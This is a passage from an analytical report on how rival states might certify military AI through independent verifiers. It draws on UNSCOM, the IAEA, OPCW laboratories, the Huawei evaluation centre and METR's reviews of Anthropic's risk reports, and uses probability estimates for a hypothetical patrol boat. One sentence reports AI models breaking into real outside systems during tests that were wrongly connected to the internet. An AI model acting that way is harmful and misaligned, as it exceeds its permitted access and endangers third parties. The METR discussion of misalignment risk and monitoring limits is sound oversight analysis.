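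UNSCOM later began listening to the radio traffic of the security services that protected both the hidden weapons and Saddam Hussein. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors carried commercial receivers in 1996 and 1997 and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. *Time* magazine reported that an operative from the Pentagon's intelligence agency entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team in March 1998.

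The US government admitted part of this in January 1999. It confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded transmissions, and said that UNSCOM had asked for it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials passed the intercepted material relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept other material. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called this intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. Sources in the UN Secretary-General's office alleged that the intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

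A more serious allegation followed in March. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites and a relay system that sent the pictures to its office in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed the relay hid antennas in it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM reportedly did not know, and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. Butler, his predecessor and the Secretary-General all said they had known nothing about it.

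The admissions establish that the United States collected intelligence through the inspections and did not share some of it with UNSCOM. The claims about hidden antennas and the use of intercepts for targeting come from unnamed officials. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that the first press accounts hardly agreed on which agencies had taken part or what techniques they had used.

Iraq had already banned the inspections in August 1998 and stopped all monitoring in October, so these revelations did not end them. The inspectors left just before the December air strikes. But Iraq had suspected spying for years. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to bring down the government, not because it still had weapons to hide. They also argue that the resulting lack of reassurance contributed to the 2003 war.

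The scandal also made it harder for inspectors to return. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. The new commission's inspectors did not reach Iraq until November 2002. A UN panel had concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, so UNSCOM had done much of its job. The panel wanted future monitoring to be at least as intrusive, but carried out by UN employees wherever possible.

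### Iran's dispute with the IAEA

In 2025 Iranian officials and state media accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The agency has not admitted any such leak, and no public evidence has independently confirmed one. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had obtained and studied some of the agency's confidential documents.

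Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The alleged leaks added to the distrust, but the bombing seems to have been the main cause of the break.

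IAEA inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that their only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, is 440.9 kilograms. Its guidelines call for checking this material every month, but it has not been able to do so for 17 months. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

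The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that the agency sees no technical obstacle to resuming inspections. Iran's ambassador replied that this blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

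Confidentiality is still part of the argument. Iran wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme, and asked it to make sure that nobody disclosed or misused what the agency knew. According to the Associated Press, the letter expressed concern and was not evidence of a new leak. Still, a reward of that size would be a temptation for anyone with access to the files, and the examiners of a military AI system could expect similar offers.

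The case also shows that good security inside the organisation may not be enough. An owner has to consider what its rival could do with the certifier's knowledge if relations collapsed, and whether the certifier's other members would defend it. Suspension would do more damage to an AI certificate than to a uranium count. The agency can still use an old count to judge roughly how much material to look for, whereas a software update could make the last test of the patrol boat irrelevant within a day.

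### Rules for an organisation that holds test files

The UN panel's advice on staffing is sensible. A certifier should employ its own examiners on long contracts, because an expert on loan expects to return to a government that may ask what they saw. The owner and the rival could agree on a pool of examiners in advance and each have a limited number of vetoes, which would make it harder for the owner to remove every capable examiner.

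UNSCOM's main problem was that it relied on foreign governments to interpret the recordings, so those governments saw the raw material first. Permanent staff would not have solved this. An AI certifier would need its own analysts, computers and test equipment. If it had to borrow a device, experts from both sides should be able to open it before use. Such an inspection would have given UNSCOM a chance of finding the alleged antennas.

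Compartments limit how much any one examiner can reveal. For the boat, the people who time the gunfire would not need to see the design of the radio. The number of people matters too. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. With n people over T years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿᵀ

Over ten years this comes to about 63 per cent for 20 people and 22 per cent for five. The rate is invented, but secrets about weapons can stay useful for decades, so the risk becomes considerable even with very reliable people. The drawback of a small team for the rival is that fewer people could notice a mistake or a cover-up. A second small team could repeat part of the examination without knowing the first team's verdict.

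The certifier should also log every time someone opens, copies or moves a file, and keep the log on a system that the examiners cannot alter. A log cannot record what people remember, but at UNSCOM it would have shown that recordings went to three governments, and how much came back. The owner should see the log only after the verdict, because it would show which weaknesses the examiners were investigating.

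The rival could submit intelligence, such as its recording of the boat, for the certifier to use in choosing tests, but the rival should receive only the agreed certificate in return. Otherwise it could submit a series of tips and learn about the system from the replies.

The governing body needs limits as well. The two rivals could have equal votes and pay equal shares under a neutral chair, and the body could have no power to demand files from the staff. Neither rival should supply the head or the deputy, since UNSCOM's deputy was an American who received American intercepts. The members would see only the certificate, and they should agree beforehand on what happens after a leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* offers a starting point, with separate parts on staff conduct, protecting sensitive sites during visits and the procedure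 after an alleged breach.

Two rivals may still not find an organisation they both trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that a third party acceptable to everyone may be hard to find, and that this makes checks built into computer hardware especially attractive.

### How often states have accepted an independent verifier

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. Below that, states report on themselves without anyone checking, or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight.

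New agreements with independent verification were concentrated in the 1990s. Wan and colleagues count 17 in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

Even these figures overstate how often rivals have relied on a third party. Wan and colleagues count the INF and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other. They also count the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which each side checked with its own satellites and other intelligence. Of the four examples they give from this period, only the Chemical Weapons Convention created an international inspectorate. The United States and Russia have usually preferred to send their own inspectors, who work for the government that needs convincing.

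Wan and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to politics. They argue that strong verification appeared when rivals felt highly vulnerable, had much to lose from undetected cheating and had built up some trust, and that these conditions no longer hold. Their data show when states signed such agreements, but not why, and the work came out of a two-day research event. It still suggests that a well-designed organisation would be of little use if the two governments had no pressing reason to want one.

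### Direct and indirect verification

Everything described so far is direct verification, in which a state or an international body itself examines another state's conduct. In indirect verification, another institution, usually a regulator in the state under examination, does the detailed checking, and the international body judges whether that institution does its job properly. *Verification for International AI Governance* cites civil aviation, shipping and finance as fields with similar arrangements. According to the paper, the side that wants assurance is likely to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, while the side under examination is likely to prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets better.

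Under indirect verification of the patrol boat, the navy's own test office would run the 299 trials and keep the results. The organisation would check the office's methods, independence and record-keeping. Very little could leak, but the rival would be relying on the owner's officials, whose government could cut their budget or overrule them.

As a compromise, the organisation could examine the complete records of some trials, picked at random from the 299. But when a safety claim depends on a handful of failures, these spot checks have to cover most of the file. Suppose the boat failed three times, about what a 1 per cent failure rate would produce, and the test office rewrote those three records as passes. Even if the organisation could recognise every false record it saw, checking 45 of the 299 would give it only a 39 per cent chance of finding any. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have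 to examine 189, which would give up much of the secrecy that made indirect verification attractive.

States can also have their experts evaluate each other's countries, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Rivals could not easily do this with weapons, because the visiting experts would come from the governments each state wants to keep out. The rivals could instead ask a third state to do the analysis for both.

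## Laboratories in neutral states

If the two navies asked a third state to examine the patrol boat, that state would supply the laboratory, its staff and the legal system they work under. Chemical disarmament offers a partial precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has its own laboratory in the Netherlands, but it sends important samples to national laboratories it has approved in advance.

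### How chemical inspectors use national laboratories

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. They include the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, but also two laboratories each from the United States, Russia and China, and one from Iran. Most belong to armed forces or defence ministries. The system therefore depends on how the OPCW checks the laboratories' work rather than on any one laboratory being neutral.

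A laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard and either three As or two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. It must normally take a test every year. The test samples contain a few relevant chemicals at 1 to 50 parts per million, according to Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*. The organisers often add something like diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to find. A laboratory must confirm each chemical with at least two techniques, and it fails if it names a wrong one.

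The laboratories also help test one another. In the round that ended in March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. The OPCW (2026) reported that 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A by identifying all seven chemicals with enough supporting data.

Inspectors divide each sample they collect into eight parts, according to the OPCW's guide to sampling. The inspected state keeps one, and the inspectors use two on site and reserve five for outside analysis. At least two outside laboratories then analyse the sample independently. Each receives three unmarked containers, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One contains the real sample, one a control sample to which the OPCW has added a known chemical, and one a blank with no relevant chemicals. If a laboratory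 misses the chemical in the control or finds one in the blank, its other results are unreliable.

The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal with laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. All three identified the control chemical, reported nothing in the blank and found the same chemical in the main sample. One found an additional chemical after concentrating the sample heavily. The rehearsal also exposed weak physical security at the OPCW's own laboratory, which would have needed guards around the clock in a real case.

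Certifiers could use the same method on the patrol boat. Each laboratory would receive three sealed copies of the timer that cuts power to the gun: the one being certified, one with a planted fault and one known to work. The planted fault might let an intermittent radio signal restart the countdown. Engineers from outside the owner's navy would have to build the faulty copies, because the owner could choose a fault so obvious that even a poor laboratory would catch it.

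Using the rivals' own laboratories would be harder. A vial of contaminated soil reveals little about how an army fights, so a Russian laboratory can analyse a sample that concerns the United States. A rival's engineers would learn much more from the boat's radio receiver, and they would probably recognise it even without a label. The laboratory's nationality therefore matters more for AI than for chemistry.

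Some states will not even send chemical samples abroad. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no sample collected in the United States would leave the country for analysis. An owner with a similar rule might let the neutral laboratory's staff visit its naval base but refuse to ship the timer to the laboratory.

### The Salisbury case

In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a team to check Britain's identification of the nerve agent.

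The team took blood from the three patients after checking their identity documents, and collected samples from contaminated places. It also obtained portions of the samples British officials had taken, to check the British analysis, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a post on the chemical weapons blog The Trench, reports that two laboratories analysed the blood and two others the environmental samples. On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The public summary did not name the chemical or identify who had used it. The name appeared only in a classified report available to member states.

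Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to be quoting a confidential report from the Spiez Laboratory. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, he said the samples contained traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and of a precursor used to make it. He said that NATO armies had once stocked BZ and that Russia had not. He also acknowledged that the samples contained A-234, one of the Novichok nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, but called its presence strange, according to DW.

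The OPCW's director-general answered on 18 April that the OPCW's own chemists had put the precursor in the control sample, and that two laboratories had correctly reported it. The laboratories had found nothing in the Salisbury samples except the nerve agent, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). Lavrov had presented the result of a successful quality check as a finding about the poisoning.

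Spiez could not defend itself because, according to a spokesman, its contract barred it from confirming or denying anything. The OPCW keeps secret which laboratories work on a case and, to protect their identities, withholds their full reports from member states. Switzerland's delegation could say only that Spiez, whether or not it had taken part, would not have written a report in those words. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia remained sceptical after the explanation.

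The laboratories' chemistry held up, but it did not persuade Russia. That is weak evidence against certification between rivals, because Russia was accused of attempted murder and had an obvious reason to reject the result. A navy that had asked for a certificate about the patrol boat might want to believe it. Russia had also demanded a part in the investigation, but its proposal for a joint inquiry with Britain won only six votes in the OPCW's Executive Council. Two rivals designing their own arrangement could agree beforehand on who may watch the tests and what the laboratory may publish if one side misquotes it. The intermediary could also give each government a sealed record of the planted faults, to open only if a leaked result led to a dispute.

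Hackers were a threat too. On 13 April, the day before Lavrov's speech, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their hire car, parked at the hotel next door, held working equipment for breaking into wireless networks, with the antenna hidden under a jacket, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), which reprints the Dutch government's account. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that the four planned to travel on to Spiez and target the laboratory there. Russia called the charges groundless, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*.

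The Dutch government acted because a host state is responsible for the security of international organisations on its territory. British agencies helped it, although Britain was a party to the Salisbury dispute. A neutral state hosting military AI tests would need counter-intelligence services good enough to protect the laboratory without outside help. If it relied on one rival for warnings about the other, the second rival would have reason to doubt the laboratory's neutrality.

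### Britain and Norway practise an inspection

The OPCW's laboratories analyse samples brought to them, whereas the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, rehearsed a visit to a secret site. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo of the London research group VERTIC, the initiative was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without them had worked together on how to verify that a warhead had been taken apart. VERTIC took part as an independent observer.

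The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help a state such as Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so Norwegian inspectors could not be allowed to learn how a warhead works. The two countries therefore swapped roles in their first full exercise, held in Norway in 2009, so that nobody could give away a real secret. Norwegians played the owners of an imaginary nuclear weapon, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of the real material, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons.

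The exercise had two stages. During a familiarisation visit, the inspectors learned the layout of the site and worked out with their hosts what they would need to see. During a later monitoring visit, they followed the mock weapon through dismantlement. Under the managed access rules, escorts accompanied the inspectors and containers hid the sensitive parts. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation measurements to check that nobody had removed or swapped anything between stages. In a later exercise in Britain, Norwegians played the inspectors.

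The two countries also built an information barrier, a detector that measures a hidden object and shows only whether it passes. They designed it jointly because neither the host nor the inspectors would have trusted a device the other had made alone. Each side still needed a way to check that nobody had altered the device after it was built.

The inspectors could follow a sealed container between rooms, but that did not prove that the object inside had been a real warhead when it arrived. A laboratory testing the patrol boat's timer would have the same problem if the owner supplied a unit prepared specially for the test.

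The exercises support the idea that people without access to weapon secrets can do useful inspection work. They are much weaker evidence about neutrality, since Britain and Norway are both members of NATO and neither had much reason to cheat or to exploit what it learned about the other. Two hostile navies would also have to deal with the politics, which Cliff and colleagues observe that exercises of this kind leave aside to focus on a narrow technical process.

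### What neutrality would require

Whether a state counts as neutral depends on which rivals it is serving. Sweden and Finland stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War, but both have now joined NATO, so Russia would be unlikely to accept either as a host. Switzerland remains outside NATO, but it adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Russia no longer treats it as neutral. India and Pakistan might accept Switzerland as an intermediary even if Russia and the United States could not.

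Formal neutrality also does little to prevent infiltration. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. A rival would want to vet the laboratory's owners, suppliers and senior staff no matter how good the host's diplomatic record was.

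The laboratory would probably depend on foreign technology as well. Most advanced AI chips are American designs made in Taiwan, and the US government controls their export. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have capped sales to most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, but withdrew it before it took effect. If the laboratory rented computing from an American cloud company, a 2018 US law could require that company to hand over data held abroad. If the laboratory needed the US government's goodwill to keep working, it could hardly serve China as a neutral tester.

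The amount of computing needed for a test depends on the safety claim. Testing the patrol boat's timer requires radio equipment, a firing circuit and ordinary computers, all of which a laboratory could buy and inspect in advance. Testing how well a system recognises ships might require many specialised chips. The rivals might prefer to run that test in a neutral data centre whose hardware they have both inspected and continue to monitor.

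Few neutral states have staff who have tested armed autonomous boats. A strong university department would know about machine learning but might know little about naval radios or electronic warfare. Test organisers could adapt the OPCW's system to measure competence without relying on reputation. Candidate laboratories could examine controllers with faults known to the organisers, and lose their approval if they did badly. Each test would need new faults, since laboratories would learn to look for the old ones.

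The host government's legal powers are another danger. A court could order the laboratory to hand over its files, or a new government could take over the building during a war. In 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and suspended the order some weeks later. The host could promise in a treaty to treat the test site like an embassy, which its police may not enter without permission. It might break that promise in a serious crisis, so the laboratory should also hold as little as possible. The owner could bring the timer for two weeks, keep the encryption keys to its files and take everything home after the verdict, leaving only a sealed copy of the test record in case of a dispute.

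The neutral state might also keep what it learns for its own use. Its laboratory would see how one navy's boat recognises a valid signal and where its timer fails, and the same for the other navy's boat if both took part. The host may have its own navy and an arms industry that would like this information. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Britain and Norway shared legal limits on disclosing warhead designs, but no comparable treaty restricts the spread of military AI know-how. A contract could bar the examiners from defence work for several years, but they would still remember what they had seen. It is safer to choose a safety claim that examiners can check without learning many secrets, as they can with the boat's.

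The test site must have no connection to outside networks, because a model under test could use one to attack real systems. Anthropic disclosed in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents, during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The laboratory would also need shielded rooms and a ban on wireless devices, because intruders could attack from nearby. The US indictment alleges that the Russian teams travelled to their targets when hacking from home had failed.

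### Testing the patrol boat at two laboratories

The rivals could ask laboratories in two neutral states to examine the boat, and issue a certificate only if both passed it. This protects the rival against a mistake, a bribe or political pressure at one of them. Suppose that each laboratory wrongly passes an unsafe boat 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both pass it is

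0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 per cent. Laboratories that use the same tools will rarely make independent errors.

Suppose that both use the same radio simulator, and that it cannot reproduce the flickering signal that restarts the timer. Let s be the share of unsafe boats with a fault that the shared simulator cannot show. Both laboratories pass all of these. Each also passes a fraction q of the other unsafe boats, through mistakes of its own. Then

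chance that one laboratory is wrong = s + (1 − s)q

chance that both are wrong = s + (1 − s)q²

If s is 5 per cent, q must be about 5.3 per cent for each laboratory to have the same overall error rate of 10 per cent. The chance that both pass an unsafe boat is then about 5.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Adding a third laboratory with the same simulator would reduce the chance that all of them pass it only to about 5.0 per cent, whereas with three independent laboratories it would be 0.1 per cent.

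Agreement between two laboratories is also weaker evidence when they share a set of test cases. If neither laboratory tries a link that returns every nine seconds, their agreement is no evidence of how the boat behaves when that happens. Teams that write their own cases may still choose some of the same ones, because they trained at similar universities or read the same test manual. A leaked set is worse, since the owner could tune the boat to pass at both laboratories.

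Chemistry offers a real example of an error in a shared tool. Most of the OPCW's laboratories begin by comparing their measurements with reference libraries. In a 2023 proficiency test, a widely used library gave the Livermore chemists the wrong compound, with a stated probability of 85 per cent. Koester and colleagues describe how they discovered the error by making that compound and finding that it did not match. Any laboratory that trusted the library would have made the same mistake, and two such laboratories would have confirmed each other's wrong answer.

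The test that ended in March 2026 also shows errors clustering, though for a different reason. Nine of the 25 regular participants failed to provide enough data to confirm one chemical, while two to four failed to do so for each of the other six. If the OPCW had picked two participants at random, the chance that both had failed on the difficult chemical would have been 12 per cent, compared with at most 2 per cent for any other. Only two of the nine were on the approved list, so the 12 per cent figure overstates the risk in a real investigation, but it still shows that a second laboratory helps least when the problem is hard for all of them.

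The remedy is to have the laboratories use different methods. One could connect the real timer to a radio, jam the signal in many ways and record when the gun loses power. The other could study the circuit and the timer's code, and try to prove that no sequence of signals keeps the gun powered beyond ten seconds. Each should choose its own test cases and keep them from the other until both have reported. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes a similar chemical investigation, in which Dutch and German laboratories combined diverse methods on one victim's tissues and reached matching results. The organisers could also plant faults and count how often both laboratories miss the same ones, to estimate how far their errors overlap.

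A second laboratory also makes it harder for a safe boat to pass. If each wrongly fails a safe boat 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will fail it 19 per cent of the time. The problem is worse if each runs its own series of 299 trials, because a boat that fails in 0.5 per cent of link losses has a 22 per cent chance of passing one series but only a 5 per cent chance of passing two. The owner should instead negotiate one statistical series that both laboratories watch, and let them divide the searches for hidden faults. The two navies should also decide beforehand what happens when the laboratories disagree. A third laboratory could settle the matter using another method, but a third group of people would then know how the boat works.

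## Independent auditors

The two navies could instead hire a private company or a non-profit to examine the patrol boat. Such auditors already work inside AI companies, where they read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can't fully check. The most detailed recent example is the work of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who share their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

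### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

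The next review covered the risk that models might act against their developer's wishes when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

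METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included training metrics, computing budgets, forecasts and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

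Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

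Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. As Brinsa reports, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

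On the same day, METR published a companion to the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. A certificate that the patrol boat's failure rate is "below 1 per cent" could likewise hide a rate just under that limit.

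### What a reader without access can conclude

Someone who sees only a favourable verdict has to allow for the possibility that the auditor would have approved anything. Suppose that an honest, competent auditor passes 95 per cent of safe boats and 5 per cent of unsafe ones, and that the rival starts out thinking the boat equally likely to be either. Let c be the probability that the auditor passes whatever it sees, because the owner controls it or has shown it only favourable evidence. After a pass, the probability that the boat is safe is

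[c + 0.95(1 − c)] / [1 + c]

If c is the chance that the auditor passes every boat, the rival can be 95 per cent sure that a passed boat is safe when c is zero, 80 per cent sure when c is one in five and 65 per cent sure when c is one half. An auditor who passes everything would never report a failure, so the rival can be 95 per cent sure that a failed boat is unsafe whatever the value of c, provided the auditor has no reason to fail boats falsely.

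By this reasoning, METR's criticisms are its most credible findings, since an auditor beholden to the company it audits would be unlikely to call that company's evidence inadequate. The estimate that progress had doubled is harder to classify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, so the company may not have minded an outside estimate that supported his warning.

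Readers can also compare a verdict with what they already know. According to Mowshowitz, released models alone suggested an acceleration of about 1.7 times, so METR's figure of 1.9 from the fuller set was not much higher. But an analysis that included other developers' models gave only 1.4. For the patrol boat, the rival would have to use its own recordings in place of a public record.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one. She also thinks AI companies' current safety claims are too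 vague for anyone to verify.

Cotra's argument is strong for a question like METR's, where much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is weaker for the boat, because two competent people with a stopwatch should agree on when the gun stopped. The rival would still have to trust the auditor's honesty and its choice of trials, but checking a precise claim involves fewer judgement calls that the auditor could hide.

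It also helps when an auditor can say whether the hidden material affected its conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where noted. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could judge whether the redactions mattered. An auditor of the patrol boat could include a one-line statement of this kind in the certificate.

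### The Huawei centre in Britain

METR and Anthropic are from the same country and broadly share an interest in safe AI. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is closer to an audit between rivals. Huawei, a Chinese company, opened it in Banbury in 2010 so that Britain could look for weaknesses and backdoors in Huawei equipment meant for British phone and broadband networks.

Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who were British and held high-level security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept Huawei as the owner but gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the leading role in senior appointments. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. An accounting firm audited the centre's independence from Huawei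 headquarters every year.

The engineers could study the equipment and its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In 2019 the board reported that software for one type of base station contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of those versions had publicly known flaws, and with so many copies it was hard to be sure of fixing them all. The board blamed poor engineering, and British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

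The board said in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment. One reason was that the engineers struggled to show that the code they had read would produce exactly the software running in British networks, so they could find flaws in the code but could not certify the equipment. In 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions that forced Huawei to change its chip supply. British officials thought this change would make its products too hard to assess.

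The centre produced very damaging findings about Huawei even though Huawei paid for it. Britain's control over appointments and its power to shut Huawei out of the market probably helped make this possible. A navy has no customer that could threaten it with lost sales. Huawei was also selling the equipment to British companies, which could take it apart themselves, so showing the centre its code revealed less than it would for a weapon.

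The centre was also not neutral. Britain was the distrustful side, and the inspectors were its own citizens, overseen by an agency that also spies on foreign networks. Until Huawei fixed a flaw that the engineers reported, it could have been a way into Huawei equipment in other countries. The equivalent for the patrol boat would be a laboratory that the owner pays for and the rival's security-cleared engineers run, which few navies would consider.

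### Source-code viewing centres

Other companies let governments read their code on company premises. Microsoft began a programme for this in 2003, with Russia and China among the early participants, and later opened "transparency centers" in Redmond, Brussels, Singapore, Beijing and Brasília. Officials use Microsoft's computers to study the code of products such as Windows and can't take a copy away. This is the kind of managed access that arms inspectors use, except that each government inspects the code itself instead of relying on an intermediary.

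Reuters reported in 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let an outside tester, the Russian company Echelon, examine the source code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect intrusions into its networks. Echelon, which had military ties, was working for a Russian defence agency that had to approve the product before Russian public bodies could buy it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that the review took place at its own site outside Russia and that no code left it. But Echelon's head told Reuters that the company had to report any vulnerability it found to the Russian government, after telling the developer, so keeping the code on site would do little to keep Echelon's findings from that government.

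Openness may also fail to persuade. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened a centre for viewing its code in Zurich in 2018, but the United States still banned sales of its software in 2024. The United States was largely concerned that the Russian government could give Kaspersky orders in future, which inspecting the current code could not rule out.

An auditor could check the patrol boat's timer by reading its code, because it is a small program. Target recognition depends on millions or billions of numbers that the system learned in training, and nobody can read those line by line, so an auditor would have to run the system on test cases.

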